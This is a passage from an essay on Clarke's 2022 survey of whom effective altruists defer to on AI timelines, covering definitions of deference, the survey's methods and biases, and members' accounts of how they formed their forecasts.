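# Survey evidence on how effective altruists formed their AI timeline beliefs

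## AI timelines, deference and the worry about a few shared sources

Members of the effective altruism movement try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and then to do it. Many of them now rank the risks of advanced artificial intelligence among the world's most pressing problems, so they care a great deal about when AI will become capable enough to transform the world. A person's forecast of that date is their AI timeline. In conversation, people usually give only a median year, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.

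People's AI timelines refer to different events. Some people mean the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work humans do. Others mean transformative AI, which they define by its effects on the world. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord sets the threshold at AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Because of these differences, comparing the years people give may not show whether they agree.

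The median also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Ord's median is 2038, but he gives 80% probability to a range from 3 to 100 years ahead. He makes the same point about Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI early. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but he gives a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years.

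Much of the discussion happens on the EA Forum and LessWrong, which share many users. The EA Forum is the movement's main discussion board, where members post, comment, vote and maintain a wiki. LessWrong is an older site about reasoning and AI that grew out of a group blog called Overcoming Bias. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, funds a good deal of the work. It began in 2011 as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, and became independent in 2017, according to the EA Forum entry on its history. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* links the name change to its growing number of donors. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report for Open Philanthropy, known as "bio anchors", that forecast transformative AI from estimates of the computation it would need.

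### Why the date matters

In an interview recorded in May 2026 for 80,000 Hours, the career-advice organisation he co-founded, Benjamin Todd described three AI scenarios and what they imply for careers. AI companies might automate their own research within a couple of years and reach AGI around 2030 or sooner. Bottlenecks might delay an automated researcher until the early 2030s, or progress might stall for decades. In the fastest scenario, a student starting a degree could graduate too late to help, but ten years of working up through government might multiply that person's ability to help by 10 or even 100. Todd concludes that most people should aim for a little later than the shortest scenario, and that people already established in their careers can concentrate on it.

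In Ord's example, a book needs about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so he expects the book to have 80% of the value it otherwise would. Someone whose median estimate for transformative AI was four years away would have to cut its value by more than half.

How fast donors should spend depends partly on when they expect AGI. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who holds all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder splits spending between safety research and influence over AI development, and the remaining money earns a return. Spending within a year has diminishing returns, and the chance of a good outcome rises along an S-shaped curve with the research and influence the funder has when AGI arrives. If the safety problem is of medium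 difficulty, the best average spending rate for the rest of the 2020s is about 30% of capital a year for an AGI median of 2030, 12% for 2040 and 10% for 2050. Moving the median from 2040 to 2030 therefore more than doubles the recommended rate. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was actually spending at most 3% a year. The model's inputs are their own guesses, and they urge readers to substitute others.

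Budgets have grown too. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Shorter timelines are one stated reason for the urgency. Another is that the funder wants the field to be ready for a possible wave of new philanthropic money. The head of the programme thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI takes longer.

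AI timelines also affect which problems people prioritise. Todd spent years building up effective altruism partly because a community can change its priorities later. As timelines shortened, he came to think the case for working directly on AI had grown stronger. His organisation, 80,000 Hours, has also narrowed its strategy towards AGI, and it acknowledges that this bet might fail.

### One person, two answers

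Suppose someone works through the arguments and arrives at a median AGI date of 2060. A forecaster she trusts a good deal, who has studied the question for much longer, says 2035. When a friend asks for her timeline, she answers 2045.

Her independent impression is 2060, the year she would give based on the arguments alone. Her all-things-considered view, which also takes account of what other people believe, is 2045. She moved from the first to the second by deference, which means she changed her belief because of what the forecaster believes and how much she trusts him, without weighing his arguments. If she took a weighted average of his year and her own, she gave his 60% of the weight.

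MichaelA (2021), in *Independent impressions*, defines an independent impression as one that can take account of other people's arguments but not the mere fact that they hold a view. If she had read the forecaster's report, found a mistake in her own estimate and moved to 2045 for that reason, 2045 would be her independent impression and she would not have deferred.

Her friend hears only her stated answer of 2045. Suppose he has no view of his own and averages her answer with the forecaster's 2035, which he has also heard. He gets 2040. If she had given him her own estimate of 2060 instead, he would have got a date between 2047 and 2048. He has counted the forecaster's opinion twice, because her 2045 already reflected it. Aaron Gertler's 2018 post *EA Concepts* gives a similar case, in which two friends, Aaron and Max, estimate the chance of rain. The post's figures imply that Aaron starts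 at 60% and Max at 80%. Aaron speaks first, so Max averages the two estimates and reports 70%. Aaron then averages that with his own 60% and gets 65%. They use the same rule but reach different estimates because Max never told Aaron his original 80%.

MichaelA recommends that people keep track of both their own impressions and their all-things-considered views, say which one they are stating, and base decisions on the all-things-considered view. A commenter called xccf objected to basing career decisions on that view, arguing that it could lead too many people to work on the most likely scenario. If everyone followed their own impressions instead, xccf argued, the distribution of work across the community would roughly match its members' combined independent views. MichaelA replied that people have different strengths and cannot all become experts on every question relevant to their careers.

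A harder problem is whether people can keep the two views apart for long. Emrik, another commenter, thought that each would influence the other. EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the concept to a 2008 exchange on Overcoming Bias and records that the economist Robin Hanson soon asked where the boundary lay. For example, if one person has just looked a fact up in an encyclopedia and another dimly remembers doing so long ago, it is unclear whether the result is an impression or a borrowed belief. Most of what anyone knows about AI comes from reading, so the question arises for almost every timeline.

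### Clarke's suspicion

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (October 2022), Clarke applied this distinction to how people share timelines. Clarke suspected that many people reported a timeline but only a small fraction had put in the effort to form an independent impression. People seldom explained how they had reached their number. If Clarke was right, members were treating one another's views as separate pieces of evidence, although everything the community knew about the question came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

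Clarke gave ten only as an example ("e.g.") and offered the whole claim as a suspicion, without a count to support it. At Kokotajlo's suggestion, Clarke attached a 30-second survey to find out. Ninety-one users of the two sites answered, and the results came out in March 2023.

Clarke feared that people would become overconfident, in the sense of being too slow to change their views, because they thought they had more evidence than they did. A community that keeps hearing the same figures may believe it has mostly settled the question. Clarke also expected that people who talked to each other most would form subgroups with similar dates for no good reason, though a footnote says it can be useful for different groups to work from different assumptions. And people who never discuss how they defer have no chance to notice that they are doing it badly. Clarke advised people to name their source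 when they give a date, and to ask others for theirs. Clarke considered "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines" a perfectly good answer, as was admitting to having no idea whom to trust.

In one reply, Evan Gaensbauer recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI would soon reach some threshold, which he could no longer identify. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying it. He traced the claim through a couple of them to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who was the only original source as far as Gaensbauer could tell. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, so the story supports Clarke's account of how opinions spread but doesn't show that the opinions were bad.

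Hidden chains of deference may be a worse problem than reliance on a few sources. In *Deferring*, published five months before Clarke's post, Cotton-Barratt (2022) argued that communities have no good alternative to long chains of deference, since nobody can master every field or even learn whom to trust in each. But when people cannot see the chain, they cannot tell how many times others have reached a view independently, and they may keep repeating it for some time after its originators have changed their minds. Cotton-Barratt was more comfortable with a group that openly defers to a single expert report or prediction market, because everyone can see what is happening.

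That answers part of Clarke's worry. Openness about sources stops people from counting one report many times, but everyone who relies on the report will still share any mistake in it.

Whether effective altruists should defer to one another at all is a separate question. *Tools for deferring gracefully* treats deference as unavoidable because a person faces so many questions, and looks for ways to limit the harm it does. Trammell's *Ingroup Deference* (2023) starts from the view that, to a first approximation, it makes no sense for effective altruists to defer to each other.

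### What counts as deferring

Commenters replying to Clarke soon began discussing what "deferring" means. One of them, aaron_mai, pointed out that it could mean adopting another person's probability for a claim, moving towards that probability, or treating the person's opinion as evidence for or against the claim. These can lead to different probabilities, and can even move a reader's estimate in opposite directions. For example, if a reader is 90% confident that AGI will arrive by 2060 and a respected forecaster says 70%, adopting the forecaster's probability takes the reader down to 70%, while moving halfway towards it gives 80%.

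Treating the forecaster's view as evidence can raise the reader's own probability, because the forecaster also thinks the claim more likely true than false. In a follow-up, aaron_mai cited a rule that people who start with no evidence about a claim should multiply their own odds by the other person's. The reader's odds of 9 to 1 (90%) times the forecaster's 7 to 3 (70%) give 21 to 1, or about 95%. The multiplication is sound only if the forecaster knows things the reader does not. If the reader's 90% already came from reading that same forecaster, the rule counts the same evidence twice, a situation Clarke suspected was common.

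Clarke replied that the community's usage came closest to treating opinions as evidence, and pointed to the EA Forum wiki. *Epistemic deference*, in a version last edited in April 2023, defines the term as updating one's beliefs in response to what others appear to believe, even if one ignores their reasons or finds them unpersuasive. This covers small updates as well as adopting a view outright. Cotton-Barratt first defines deferring as adopting another person's view in place of one's own, but also allows for partial deferring, in which a friend's opinion only decides a close call.

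Cotton-Barratt also distinguishes deferring to someone who knows more from deferring to authority, which means following a plan because of a job or an agreement. For example, an employee who privately expects AGI in 2050 can spend a year preparing for AGI to arrive by 2030 on a manager's instructions. Cotton-Barratt worries that such working assumptions turn into beliefs without anyone deciding that they should.

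What a survey of deference measures therefore depends on the definition. The woman who answered 2045 defers on the wiki's definition, but not if deferring means adopting someone's probability outright. Persuasion is harder still to classify. In another reply under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (evidently the author, since the reply speaks for the survey) argued that accepting an argument because you find it convincing is not deference. Clarke left the survey unchanged, but conceded that the concept was even less clear in the community than Clarke had thought. So a respondent who wrote "Ajeya Cotra" might have meant "I trust her" or "her report convinced me", and only the first is deference in the wiki's sense. One of Clarke's own model answers falls between the two. In it, a person spends half an hour putting their own numbers into the bio anchors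 framework and gets a median of 2030, which is still subject to any flaws in the framework.

Respondents may also misjudge how much they defer. Emrik argued that when someone hears "AI is N years away" followed by technical reasons, they often use the reasons as an excuse to trust the speaker, and come away feeling they have thought it through. Clarke admitted to having done this "loads". Such people would sincerely report an independent view, so the survey would undercount deference. Geoffrey Miller described an influence that a list of trusted names cannot capture, which he called anti-deference. If a critic such as Gary Marcus says that deep learning cannot lead to AGI, community members who distrust him may respond by expecting AGI sooner.

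Several kinds of evidence can help show where the forecasts came from, but each covers only part of the question. Members can name the people they defer to, though their answers depend on how well they know their own influences and how the question is worded. First-person accounts show how particular people reached their views, but only those who chose to write. Theory and laboratory experiments on copying can establish that false agreement is possible, but not that it happened here. The history of the trusted reports can reveal shared assumptions. Surveys of the forecasts measure how far people agree, but do not separate copying from independent judgement. Changes in the forecasts over time can help check whether members updated when a trusted forecaster did or when developments in AI surprised them.

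## The 2022 survey of whom people defer to

Clarke posted the survey link on the EA Forum on 10 October 2022 and cross-posted it to LessWrong. Anyone who saw the link could respond. The form asked only whom respondents deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Clarke collected 91 responses that month. Some respondents answered with an organisation, a forecasting website, a report or their own judgement rather than an individual.

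The results took more than five months to appear. Clarke had promised them for February 2023 but published them on 30 March. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) summarises the findings and links to the anonymised answers. A collaborator, McCaffary, cleaned the data, wrote the code for the counts and charts, and decided with Clarke which charts to publish.

The responses date from 2022, even if the survey is described as a "2023 survey." People responded before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the data cannot show whether those releases changed anyone's mind about whom to trust.

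### The names respondents gave

The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the bio anchors report, and the respondent's own "inside view", another term for an independent impression. Respondents gave each of these at least twice as often as any of the remaining answers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky made up a middle group. Respondents named each of them at least about twice as often as any source further down the list, including Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Christiano researches AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy.

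Cotra had at least twice as many mentions as Kokotajlo or Yudkowsky, who each had about twice as many as anyone in the long tail, so she had at least about four times as many as anyone in the tail. Even if all 91 respondents had named her, nobody in the tail could have had more than about 23 mentions. Cotra and "inside view" together must also have had at least as many mentions as the middle group combined.

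The ratio between two people's counts doesn't determine what share of respondents named either of them. Cotra would have twice Kokotajlo's count if 40 people had named her and 20 had named him, or if 16 had named her and 8 had named him. But 44% of respondents would have named her in the first case, and only 18% in the second. A community in which nearly half the members defer to one person is more prone to shared mistakes than one in which fewer than a fifth do.

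Many people were each named by only a few respondents. The main chart leaves out anyone whom only one respondent named, and Clarke listed those people separately. Clarke had expected less variety, and had also expected more respondents to name Metaculus and the surveys in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers for their forecasts. Clarke was glad to be wrong on both counts. Clarke wrote that many of the researchers in those surveys seemed to hold inconsistent views, and that there is little reason to expect AI experts to be good at forecasting AGI, since forecasting isn't their job and they probably don't practise it.

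In a comment on the results, Vasco Grilo pointed to a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, which gave weights for averaging published forecasts. Among forecasts based on judgement, Epoch gave 40% of the weight to Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong track records, 23% to Metaculus, 17% to Cotra and 12% to Karnofsky. Epoch therefore gave more weight to groups of forecasters, while the survey's respondents deferred more to individuals who had published long arguments. The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, because Epoch was judging how much each forecast should count and the survey counted how often people mentioned each source.

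The survey gives some support to Clarke's suspicion that the community relies on a small number of sources, since respondents named five people clearly more often than anyone else. Taken at face value, it counts against Clarke's suspicion that few members think independently, because "inside view" was one of the two most common answers.

Each respondent could give up to three answers, so one person could name both themselves and someone else. Clarke's summary counts each answer separately, so it doesn't show which answers were given together. For example, if ten people answered "myself" and "Cotra" and another ten answered "Kokotajlo" and "Metaculus", each answer would have ten mentions. The counts would be the same if ten people answered "myself" and "Kokotajlo" and another ten answered "Cotra" and "Metaculus". But all ten people who answered "myself" also named Cotra in the first case,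 and none of them did in the second.

### Counting first place for more than third

A plain tally gives a source the same weight whether a respondent named it first or third, so Clarke and McCaffary also tried a weighted score. A source got three points each time a respondent named it first, two for second and one for third.

The choice between a plain tally and a weighted score can reverse a ranking. Suppose ten people put Ann first and 25 put Bob third. Bob wins the plain tally by 25 to 10, but if a first place earns three points and a third place earns one, Ann wins the weighted score by 30 to 25.

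In the actual data, the order changed slightly, but "Inside view" and Cotra still had at least twice the score of anyone else, and the same four people followed. Because Cotra kept her lead, her support can't have come mainly from people who used her name to fill the last blank and ranked her rivals first. If 40 respondents had put her third and 20 had put Kokotajlo first, for example, he would have beaten her by 60 points to 40.

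Clarke conceded in a footnote that Metaculus arguably didn't belong with "everyone else", but thought it fitted well enough, especially by weighted score. This suggests that people who named Metaculus tended to put it second or third rather than first.

Scoring by rank is still a poor measure of how much each source influenced a respondent. The 3-2-1 score in effect gives half of a respondent's trust to their top choice, a third to the next and a sixth to the last. A respondent who relies 90% on her own analysis and adjusts slightly towards Cotra and Christiano gives three points to "inside view" and three to other people, so she looks only half independent. Another who relies 60% on Cotra, 30% on Kokotajlo and 10% on his own analysis gives one point to "inside view", but in the plain tally he adds as much to it as she does. Because rankings omit these weights, they can make a community look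 either more or less independent than it is.

### Grouping sources that share assumptions

Clarke and McCaffary also considered whether the people named were all separate sources. They thought some held highly correlated views because those views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. *AI timelines deference*, McCaffary's short note accompanying the code, mentions co-writing a report and repeatedly expressing similar views in public as signs of this.

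The survey grouped answers into five categories: an "Open Philanthropy cluster" (Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors report), a "MIRI cluster" (MIRI and Yudkowsky), Kokotajlo, "inside view", and everything else. Clarke said that the Open Philanthropy cluster could have had many other names, and that other groupings were possible.

Grouping makes the top of the list look much less diverse, because three of the five people respondents named most often belong to the Open Philanthropy cluster, leaving only three groups. If Clarke and McCaffary were right about the correlation, a respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano would have received any error in their shared assumptions from all three, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

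The cluster tally should be read with care for the same reason. Clarke counted how many times respondents deferred to each cluster. If that means counting every mention, the respondent who wrote all three names adds three to the Open Philanthropy total, while two people who each wrote only "Cotra" add two between them. The total may then be well above the number of people who relied on the cluster.

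The clusters are a guess about whose reasoning shares foundations, and people in the same cluster could still disagree about the date. Epoch's review gives median years of 2040 for Cotra and 2060 for Karnofsky, though the forecasts it covers use differing definitions of transformative AI or AGI. Metaculus, which Clarke put in a different category, had a median of 2039. Someone who deferred to Cotra could therefore have reported a date 20 years earlier than someone who deferred to Karnofsky, but almost the same date as someone who deferred to Metaculus.

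### When the named source is following someone else

The survey also recorded only one step of any chain of deference. Suppose ten people each give one answer. Four name themselves, three name Cotra, and three each name a different friend, all of whom simply adopted Cotra's date. The survey would show three people deferring to Cotra, although six rely on her directly or through a friend.

The tally gives Cotra three mentions out of ten, although six of the ten people have a timeline that comes from her. The three friends, with one mention each, wouldn't appear on Clarke's main chart, which shows only sources that at least two people named. The chart would show "inside view" ahead of Cotra by four to three, even though more people rely on her than on themselves.

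Real friends would usually think partly for themselves. If each of the three friends had given half the weight to Cotra and half to an independent estimate, her share of the group's opinion would be about 45%, still 1.5 times her share in the tally.

Clarke suspected that some of the people in the "everyone else" category were deferring to people in the other clusters, and took this to mean that there was more deference than the results suggested. The form already records the three people who named friends as deferring, but it doesn't show that their sources are not independent of each other or of Cotra. Some of the variety that surprised Clarke may therefore not have been real.

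When Clarke announced the survey, Emrik hoped it would catch some "deference cycles", in which people defer to each other in a loop. The published answers can't reveal one because they are anonymous. Even if Kokotajlo or Christiano had filled in the form, nobody could tell which row was theirs and see whom they had named. To trace a chain, a researcher would have to ask the same question of the people whom respondents named, and repeat this until no new names came up. That would be feasible with a few dozen sources, and it would be a better test of Clarke's "ten people" than a larger sample of forum users.

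### Who answered

The respondents were self-selected, since they had to come across a post about AI timelines and care enough to follow the link. Clarke listed this first among the survey's limitations and thought the sample probably didn't represent forum users, let alone everyone who discusses timelines or bases decisions on them.

Survey designers can limit the problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the organization does this in its large surveys of machine-learning researchers. It obscured the topic in its invitations to reduce self-selection by people with a special interest in it. It also paid respondents, told them about the survey in advance and sent many reminders. It had test respondents talk aloud about what they thought each question meant, and it asks some questions in several ways because earlier answers had depended on the wording. Nobody would expect all this of a 30-second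 form, but a few talk-aloud tests would have taken little effort and would probably have exposed the confusion over the word "defer" that commenters raised within hours of Clarke's post.

Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports on surveys of the movement up to 2024. Engagement with effective altruism predicted people's priorities far better than anything else, and highly engaged respondents rated AI risks higher than less engaged ones did. The surveys asked about causes and did not directly measure deference. Still, people who respond to a post on AI timelines are probably more involved than the average member and have probably thought more about the question. If so, Clarke's results would overstate how much people in the wider movement thought independently.

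The form may also have missed the people who deferred most. Evan Gaensbauer commented under the announcement that he had spent a year asking people, mostly online, whom they were relying on. Some didn't answer, and others told him, "I've just heard a lot of people saying this". People who defer to no one in particular would struggle to put a name in any of the form's three blanks, and some may have closed it. Clarke's post may also have appealed to people who were already uneasy about how much they deferred, which would push the results in the opposite direction. Without information on those who saw the link and ignored it, nobody can say which effect was larger.

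### The appeal of having an inside view

More respondents claimed an inside view than Clarke had expected. Clarke suggested that people with one might have been keener to respond, because "it's cool to say you have inside views".

The commenter jtm agreed that people might give the answer they wanted to be true, and didn't think anonymity would prevent it, because even in private a person may prefer not to admit to having no view of their own. jtm suggested that "Who do people claim to defer to?" might be a fair title for the results. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Deference on AI timelines* thought they had probably answered "inside view" but, looking back, doubted that they had had one.

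Clarke and jtm described two different problems, both of which would inflate the count for "inside view". People with real inside views may have been more likely to click on the link, which would skew the sample even if every answer was honest. Inviting a random sample of forum users would help with that. People may also have claimed inside views they didn't have, which random sampling wouldn't fix. To check for this, a researcher would need to ask what the view consisted of, for instance which considerations would move the person's median by ten years, and see whether they had an answer.

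Honest respondents could also draw the line in different places. Clarke asked how much effort a person must spend examining an argument before the conclusion counts as their own, and the form gave no guidance. Suppose two people each spend an afternoon with the bio anchors report, find nothing wrong with it and accept its conclusion. One writes "inside view" because she checked the reasoning, while the other writes "Ajeya Cotra" because the reasoning was Cotra's. Only the first counts as independent, though both did the same thing. The survey results could therefore overstate or understate independence, depending on which answer was more common. If people take pride in having an inside view, I expect more of the doubtful cases were reported as inside views, though the data can't confirm this.

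### Nudges towards naming someone else

Other features of the survey could have made people look less independent than they were. A question about whom you defer to most presupposes that you defer to someone. Someone who had worked out a timeline entirely alone could write "inside view" in one of the three blanks, and might naturally fill the other two with people whose work she respected, even if neither had changed her mind. Her answers would then mention other people twice as often as herself.

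The announcement may also have influenced the answers. It told readers that, like most people, they might not have time to form their own views, which made deferring easier to admit. Two of the three example answers in its footnote referred to Cotra's work, so anyone who read to the end of the post saw her name shortly before or after opening the form. Kokotajlo's name also appeared there.

This probably doesn't explain much of Cotra's lead. Clarke presumably used her as an example because people were already citing her, and Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky reached the middle group without being mentioned in the post. But with 91 respondents, a few people who named Cotra because they had just read her name could have widened the gap.

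The survey probably overstated how many people had formed their own view, though nobody can estimate by how much from these answers. Clarke and jtm both saw a motive for claiming an inside view, at least one likely respondent came to doubt their own claim, and Gaensbauer had met people who deferred without being able to say to whom. The case that the survey understated independence is somewhat weaker. It rests on the wording of the form and the announcement, and nobody has reported filling in a name just to complete the list.

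### Names without reasons or dates

The survey form asked only for names, so respondents did not explain why they deferred to the people they listed. A LessWrong reader asked about these reasons and also wanted to know when each respondent came to see AI risk as a severe problem. Clarke agreed that the timing would have been interesting to know. It might have shown whether newcomers deferred to Cotra while people with ten years' experience relied on themselves, or whether people kept deferring to others as they gained experience.

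Respondents' reasons matter because people can name a source while rejecting much of what it concludes. In the LessWrong replies to Clarke's announcement, one commenter was surprised that people took bio anchors so seriously, and argued that its method would have greatly overestimated the computation AI needed to match human vision and language abilities. Another replied that it was the best publicly available model by many measures, but agreed that its computation estimates were far too high. A respondent who shared the second commenter's view could reasonably have named bio anchors and still expected AGI much earlier than Cotra did.

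Clarke didn't ask respondents for their timelines either, so the survey shows whom people said they trusted but not whether that trust made their forecasts more alike. With a median year from each respondent, Clarke could have compared people who put Cotra first with people who put themselves first. If the first group had clustered around 2040 while the second was spread over many decades, that would have supported the second group's claim to have reasoned independently. If both groups had clustered around 2040, the claim would have looked weaker, although people who study the same evidence can reach the same answer independently.

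In October 2022 aaron_mai proposed a study that would measure deference more directly. Participants would give their probability for a claim about AI, see someone else's probability, and then say what they now believed. The other person might be an expert in the field, an expert in something else or a layperson. A researcher could then measure how far people moved for each kind of source and compare that with how far they should move under a theory of rational updating. The study wouldn't rely on people knowing what had influenced them. But the test would be rather artificial, since most people form their timelines over years of reading and conversation rather than from a single number.

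Nobody appears to have repeated Clarke's survey since 2023. The EA Forum copy of *Deference on AI timelines* lists one later post that links to it, a March 2024 article about part of the bio anchors report. Community polls about dates have continued. In *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, for example, EA Forum users marked their median year on a 21-position scale, starting at 2026, for events such as AI making the world "crazy", a term each person could define. The poll invited comments explaining these definitions but had no question about whose forecasts people had relied on.

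## What members say about how they reached their views

The 2022 form had no space for explanations, but some members have described elsewhere how they arrived at their dates or decided what to tell other people. One honest account can show, for example, that a person can take a date from someone else and believe they worked it out themselves, but it can't show how often this happens. People who haven't noticed their own deference can't report it. Many of these accounts are also replies to posts about deference or bad reasoning, which probably attract people with something to confess or complain about.

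### An inside view picked up from other people

The LessWrong user who came to doubt their own "inside view" answer said that view had consisted of confusion, disagreements with other people's forecasting methods, a mostly unprincipled weighing of other people's forecasts, and intuitions about AI progress that were perhaps too strong. They thought the intuitions came at least as much from spending time with a group and picking up its beliefs as from any evidence they had examined.

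The user also said where the group's beliefs came from. Cotra had said 2040 or 2050, Kokotajlo had said five or seven years, and, in the user's words, "the vibes have trickled down to me". The user would have given both forecasts less weight on first hearing them, because repetition had made them more influential than the arguments for them justified.

A date that combines two other people's forecasts can easily pass for an original estimate. Someone who in 2022 took the midpoint between Cotra's 2040 and a date six years away would have said 2034. Neither forecaster had given that year, so nobody would have recognised it as borrowed, perhaps not even the person saying it. Clarke drew a related lesson from the survey, that someone who talked to many people about timelines could shift the community's beliefs more than Clarke had expected.

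The user's account has weaknesses too. They weren't sure what they had written on the form, and they had just learned that people around them deferred to the same few names, which may have made them more likely to think they had done the same.

### Technical reasons as disguised testimony

Emrik warned that listeners use technical reasons as an excuse to trust the speaker. In the replies to Clarke's announcement, Emrik also made the stronger claim that what people take for evidence about how AI works is nearly always "disguised testimonial evidence", at least to some degree. Testimonial evidence is the fact that somebody believes something, not their reasons for believing it.

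Emrik argued in part that a speaker may not pass on counterarguments, and that a listener may have sought out a speaker who already expected AI soon. He likened this to asking philosophers of religion whether God exists. About 70% of them accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to a large survey of philosophers. People who already believe in God are presumably more likely to choose that field, so the specialists' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same could be true of people who specialise in the risks of advanced AI.

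Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, raised a similar concern about very high estimates of catastrophe, such as 80% by 2070, partly because of selection in which arguments people discover and distribute. His point about risk also applies to timelines. If ten people spend a year looking for reasons to expect AGI early and one person looks for reasons to expect it late, a reader who carefully checks every published argument may still expect AGI too early.

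Clarke's view that accepting a persuasive argument is not deference conflicts with Emrik's warning less than it seems to. When Clarke asked for clarification, Emrik narrowed the warning to cases where a listener updates on the speaker's opinion instead of assessing the speaker's reasons and allowing for how those reasons were filtered. Both could accept that real persuasion is possible, but Clarke was defining "deference", while Emrik doubted that people can tell whether they have been persuaded or are trusting the speaker.

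One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the listener would have changed their view as much if a stranger had given the same reasons. Few people can answer that about themselves, so Emrik's "nearly always" is a guess without an experiment. An experimenter could adapt aaron_mai's proposed study by giving two groups the same argument, attributed to different people.

Emrik's account makes the guess more plausible. They read Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, known as the Sequences, in 2014 and 2015. The case that AI might be dangerous made sense to them, but they were mostly deferring to Yudkowsky because they had noticed how much smarter he was. On timelines, Emrik moved towards earlier dates partly after hearing several people say that AI was coming soon. Emrik said these people thought many promising innovations were within reach, but admitted to having inferred that reason. Emrik was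 therefore persuaded at least partly by the fact that these people expected AI soon.

People can also repeat an argument while getting its conclusion wrong. An EA Forum user who replied to Sempere's post had the impression that 20% to 80% of effective altruists misunderstood the orthogonality thesis, roughly the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. These people thought the thesis showed that AI with harmful goals was extremely likely, when it shows only that such AI is possible. The estimate is too broad to be much help in judging how common the mistake was, but anyone who made it had probably not worked through the argument they were citing.

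The same user described commenting, at 80,000 Hours' invitation, on an article about careers in software engineering. The article said that many experts "now" thought it reasonably likely that current machine-learning methods could produce transformative AI. The user objected that "now" implied a growing proportion of experts and that the article gave no source. Someone senior at the AI company Anthropic replied that the proportion was increasing meaningfully and that the point was too important to lose to "measurability bias". The article's writer kept the sentence, saying they had no good data beyond some surveys but trusted that person and others to know the field.

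The writer replied in the same discussion, and the two agreed on most of what had happened, so the account of this episode is better supported than most. The writer said they had also interviewed many other experts, and that the user had thought at the time that the Anthropic figure was probably right. But the writer conceded that the sentence should have had a footnote, and said they were worried about selection bias towards shorter timelines in the community. Readers of the careers article could not have known that the word "now" was based on what people in the field had told the writer.

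### Pressure to give an acceptable number

People may also state a forecast that differs from the one they hold. In 2021 an employee of MIRI surveyed researchers about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and one commenter on the results described unintentionally understating their own forecasts. In two conversations with people they thought would be put off by high numbers, the commenter had given probabilities for transformative AI within about ten years that later seemed uncharacteristically low.

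The commenter had also answered a survey of AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020. They felt uneasy about giving their real probabilities because high numbers might make them or the community look weird. It felt odd to put 65% on things they expected many reputable effective altruists to put at only 10%, but they gave their real answers anyway. That survey was about ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so the 65% was probably not a forecast of when AI would arrive. The two conversations are better evidence that people adjust the timelines they report.

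If many researchers behaved this way, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than public statements. The 2021 survey did, but another commenter pointed out that the averages in three earlier anonymous surveys were lower. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% in August 2020, for instance, and 30% in 2021, even though the 2021 question covered only catastrophes in which AI systems fail to do what the people deploying them intended.

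Other differences between the two surveys could explain the gap. MIRI staff, who tend to be pessimistic, made up about 19% of the 2021 respondents who named an employer and about 2% of those in 2020. The 2020 form also offered 14 answers below 10% and two above 90%, which may have led respondents to think low answers were normal. The results can't show how many people gave numbers that differed from what they believed.

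In an April 2025 EA Forum post, one critic described pressure in the opposite direction. The critic predicted that at the start of 2030 there would be no AGI and that it would still not be imminent. The post described people who promote near-term forecasts as insular, closed even to gentle criticism, and hyping each other up by "saying increasingly small numbers to each other". If that was right, a member who privately expected AGI in 2060 might have kept quiet, as the 2020 respondent had been tempted to.

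The post gave no example of a member who had done so, and the discussion below it was mixed. Several people argued in detail with the author, who rewrote a paragraph in response. One commenter, also a doubter, offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Another commenter called the author's use of some test scores "somewhat disingenuous", which the author found needlessly hostile. The discussion shows that dissenters could be heard, but it doesn't include the people who decided not to write.

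The accounts from 2020 and 2025 could both be accurate, because what counts as an embarrassing forecast depends on the audience and may have changed after ChatGPT came out.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky claimed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists generally, especially those in Oxford, had reached bad timelines by invalid reasoning. He also claimed that these beliefs had controlled funding from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest AI safety funder, and he invited people to prove him wrong. His main example was the bio anchors report, whose median timeline in 2020 was about 30 years. He recalled staff telling him in person that the report was representative of Open Philanthropy's view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to be based roughly on it.

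Cotra had forecast transformative AI, though Yudkowsky called this a forecast of AGI. In a reply, Matthew Barnett quoted her definition of transformative AI as software that speeds up the growth of the world economy tenfold if people use it wherever it would be profitable. Many people use "AGI" for something much less demanding.

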